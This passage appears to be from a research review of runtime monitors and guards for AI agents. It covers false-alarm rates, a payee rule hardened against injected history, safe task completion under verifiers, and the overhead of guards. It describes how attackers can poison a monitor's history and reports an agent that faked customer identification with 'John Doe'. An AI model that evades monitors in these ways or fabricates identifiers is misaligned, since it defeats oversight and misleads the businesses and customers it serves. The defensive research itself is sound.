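- 17.7% had the first alarm at that call
- 29.9% had no alarm

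A gate could use the alarms in both of the first two groups, but a log monitor would have much more trouble using them. Where the alarm came early, the median lead was one call and the longest was 13. If an agent makes a call every two seconds, 13 calls take 26 seconds, which is less than the 35 seconds that OpenAI's Control Room may need to halt a job.

Some of the early alarms were probably luck. The rules fire on most harmless runs in the bank, so an alarm before the harmful call may have concerned a payment the customer had asked for.

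### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1% of runs contain a successful attack, the rest are harmless, and the monitor has the rates measured on AgentDojo. Out of 10,000 runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless | 2,901 | 6,999 | 9,900 |

The share of real alarms is

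(0.01 × 0.701) / (0.01 × 0.701 + 0.99 × 0.293) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4%. Someone who reviews every alarm would look at 42 runs to find one attack, and would still miss 30 attacks out of 100. At three minutes per alarm, the review would take almost 150 hours. If attacks occur in 10% of runs, the share rises to 21%, and if they occur in 0.1%, it falls to 0.24%.

Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even a monitor that caught every attack would reach only 3.3% if it still flagged harmless runs at the same rate. With detection unchanged, it would have to flag only about 0.7% of harmless runs for half of its alarms to be real. AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs are too few to show a rate that low, because a monitor that flagged none of them could still have a true rate of up to 2.4%, at 95% confidence.

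General-purpose classifiers have the same problem. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 54% of AgentDojo's injections and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. If those rates held for whole runs, about 5% of its alarms would be real. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that their generic rules are suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for automatic blocking. Even selecting runs for review seems practical only where attacks are fairly common or a quick further check can discard most of the alarms.

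### A history that the monitor can trust

A rule about known payees becomes unreliable if an attacker can write into the history that a monitor uses to decide who is known, which may be possible. Kekatos and colleagues therefore changed the rule to count a payee as known only if it appeared in the result of a lookup that the agent itself issued. The monitor stores each lookup, matches it to its result, and accepts values from that result alone, so text that merely looks like a directory entry no longer counts.

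In tests, this repair closed the gap completely. The payee rule flagged as many runs as before, with 403 of 576 successful attacks in the bank and 6 of 25 harmless runs. The repair does not help if the attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup.

The two versions of the rule give identical results on the original recordings. An engineer who compared them only on such runs would have no reason to prefer the safer one, so rules about the origin of data need tests against an attacker who knows how the monitor works.

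The researchers would also like an approval to name the exact payee and amount, and a trusted contact to date from before the current session. They could not test these conditions because the recordings lack the necessary information. They propose that every event in a trace should have twelve fields:

- the time
- the actor, the tool and the type of action
- the object and the recipient
- the source of the data and how far that source can be trusted
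- identifiers for the approval and the session
- the state before and after the event

The program that runs the agent has most of this information when it makes a call, so recording it takes little extra work. But an approval field stays empty if the user never gets a chance to approve anything, as in AgentDojo.

### Safe task completion

A replay cannot show what an agent does after a monitor blocks an action. The agent may find a permitted way to finish the task, give up, or break a different rule. *Safe task completion* accounts for these outcomes by measuring the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without any violation.

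Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested monitoring in 2,970 runs on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. They used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three setups. In the simplest, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that checked each proposed action before it took effect. The verifier had only general instructions in one of these setups, and in the other it also had the shop's or airline's safety rules. After a rejection, the model received the verifier's criticism and could try again. If the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the third went through anyway.

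The verifier stopped up to 94.1% of the calls that broke the rules. But the agent safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, arrangement and domain, and 5.3% in the other. The table compares the plain agent with the agent whose verifier had the safety rules.

| Model and domain | Completed, plain | Completed safely, plain | Completed, verifier | Completed safely, verifier |
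|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The table shows that the agents did just as badly without the verifier, so blocking did not ruin their work. With GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, the verifier raised safe completion by four percentage points. Still, blocking most bad calls did not make the agents in this experiment safe and useful.

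The 94.1% comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, and counts proposed calls instead of tasks. If an agent's forbidden call is blocked three times and then goes through, the figure includes those blocks as successes even though the task counts as unsafe. Such cases were rare. Only 28 runs reached three rejections in a row, and ending those runs as failures would have changed the result of only one task.

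Most violations involved identifiers that did not come from data the agent had retrieved. GPT-OSS-20B committed this kind of violation in 93.7% of its retail runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the shop's system accepted this as identification. A verifier would probably have allowed the search, because it was instructed to approve every customer lookup. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that checks whether each identifier appeared earlier in the session, much like the repaired payee rule.

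They also report that agents rarely recovered after a block, but some of the evidence is limited. On retail tasks, the finding that GPT-OSS-20B never succeeded after a safety rejection is based on three cases.

### Why Agent-C's results look so different

Kamath and colleagues used the same 165 τ-bench tasks and what is in effect the same measure, which they call utility. With Agent-C, safe completion went up for every model in the table:

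| Model | Retail, without → with Agent-C | Airline, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% → 73.6% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% → 53.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% → 42.1% | 12.0% → 39.3% |

One reason for the difference is the agents' skill. The models in Sah and colleagues' study completed at most 29% of tasks, even counting those completed with violations, so safe completion would have stayed below 30% even if the models had followed every rule. But skill cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B is also a small model.

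The two studies also count violations differently. Agent-C's score covers only the formal rules that Agent-C enforces, while the audit by Sah and colleagues flags any identifier without a source in retrieved data. Taken literally, that criterion would flag even an order number that the customer had typed correctly. This probably matters a great deal for GPT-OSS-20B, which completed about a fifth of its tasks and failed the audit on nearly all of them.

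Agent-C checks calls with a solver, whereas Sah and colleagues had a small language model judge its own proposals. A comparison in Agent-C's experiment suggests that the choice of checker matters. On retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard, which uses a language model as judge, reduced safe completion from 25.5% to 9.6%, while Agent-C doubled it. On airline tasks, DynaGuard made no difference with that model and helped the two smaller ones.

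Task completion also depends partly on what the agent receives after a block. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, safe completion fell from 42.1% to 36.5% when Agent-C had to resend the whole prompt instead of restarting from the rejected call. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard with formally written policies on τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 70.9% when it explained each refusal, and 68.9% when it only refused. The drop with explanations could easily be chance, but the drop without them probably is not. The two-point difference between explained and unexplained refusals is far too small to account for the gap between the two studies.

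Finally, the simulated customers differed. Agent-C used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the customer, while Sah and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. A customer who forgets an order number or goes off topic can make a task fail. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed.

### What other guards cost in useful work

Newer guards show the same range of outcomes, and their results on one benchmark poorly predict their results on another. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a model to judge individual steps. On AgentDojo, it reduced successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent's score for useful work rose slightly, from 89.7% to 90.7%. On AgentDyn, successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but the useful-work score also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%.

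*AgentGuard* (2026) learns rules for coding agents from earlier runs that went wrong. With these rules, the agent handled 62.7% of adversarial steps correctly, up from 25.0%, but its completion of harmless work fell from 49.0% to 42.0%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that false alarms were the main cause of lost work for household robots and similar agents. The agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a guard and 45.2% with a guard that had a 26.8% false alarm rate. When the same guard also received the robot's camera image, its false alarm rate fell to 18.1% and the agent completed 50.7% of safe tasks, but the guard missed more attacks.

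Telling the model the policy instead of using a guard also has drawbacks. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), when Claude Sonnet 5 didn't know the policy, it made a forbidden call in 98.5% of the test cases designed to provoke one. With the policy in its prompt, it still did so in 14.8% of them, and it refused 8.8% of harmless requests.

A more exact rule can avoid much of this loss. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied changes between an agent's decision and its action. Suppose an agent has checked that a data snapshot is valid and is about to publish it when somebody edits the snapshot's record. The edit may be a harmless note for auditors, or it may say that validation has failed. A guard that blocked after any database change stopped the agent in 100% of the harmless cases. A guard that watched only the record's version number stopped it in 80%, and a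 guard that checked the conditions for publishing stopped it in none. Safe completion over all test cases was 29.0%, 38.1% and 74.4% respectively.

None of the three guards allowed an unsafe action under the conditions the researchers had declared in advance. But when the researchers added five hazards that the exact rule didn't mention, the rule missed all five. The cruder guards are annoying partly because they react to things nobody anticipated, which is occasionally useful.

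### Time and computing power

Checking a formal rule takes very little time. Kekatos and colleagues found that MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second using at most 14 megabytes of memory. Zheng and colleagues' exact rule, which runs inside the database, took a median of 0.19 milliseconds per action.

Learned guards are much slower. The three that *StepGuard* compares took between 0.6 and 0.9 seconds per call. Inspecting every call would add 30% to 46% to the running time of an agent that makes a call every two seconds. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as plain agents. Some of the extra tokens went to the planner, so verification alone adds fewer.

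In one comparison, Agent-C, which uses a solver, slowed the agent more than AgentSpec but slightly less than DynaGuard. Tasks took an average of 333 seconds without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard. DynaGuard also needed about 14 gigabytes more graphics memory than the unguarded agent. Dantas and colleagues complain that five of the six enforcement systems they compared give no figures for overhead. They include Agent-C in the five, although Kamath and colleagues report the times above.

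### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded the main claims in the field with GRADE, a scheme from medicine that rates how likely a reported figure is to be close to the true one. Each claim starts at "High" and loses a level for each of four problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, artificial test conditions, and too few data. The lowest grade, "Very Low", means the true figure is probably substantially different from the reported one.

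Of nine claims, none kept the grade High, two received Moderate and seven Very Low. These five bear most directly on monitors:

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | 1 study of 16 agents | Moderate |
| Models write well-formed LTL more than 90% of the time | At least 4 studies | Moderate |
| Enforcing temporal rules gives 100% conformance in closed domains | 2 studies | Very Low |
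| Probabilistic monitors warn up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | 1 study | Very Low |
| Enforcement reduces safe task completion | 1 study | Very Low |

The grades are, if anything, too high, because GRADE normally starts studies without random assignment at Low, and neither claim graded Moderate would keep that grade under this rule. The grades also don't reflect the replay study or the guards published since August, which appeared after the review's search.

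A proof supports Agent-C's 100% conformance, so grading that figure by the number of experiments is not very informative. Agent-C's gain in safe completion has no such proof and needs to be replicated with other tasks and rules.

The claim about safe task completion has a more basic problem than its grade, because Dantas and colleagues base it on an experiment by Sah and colleagues in which safe completion was never lower with a verifier than without one.
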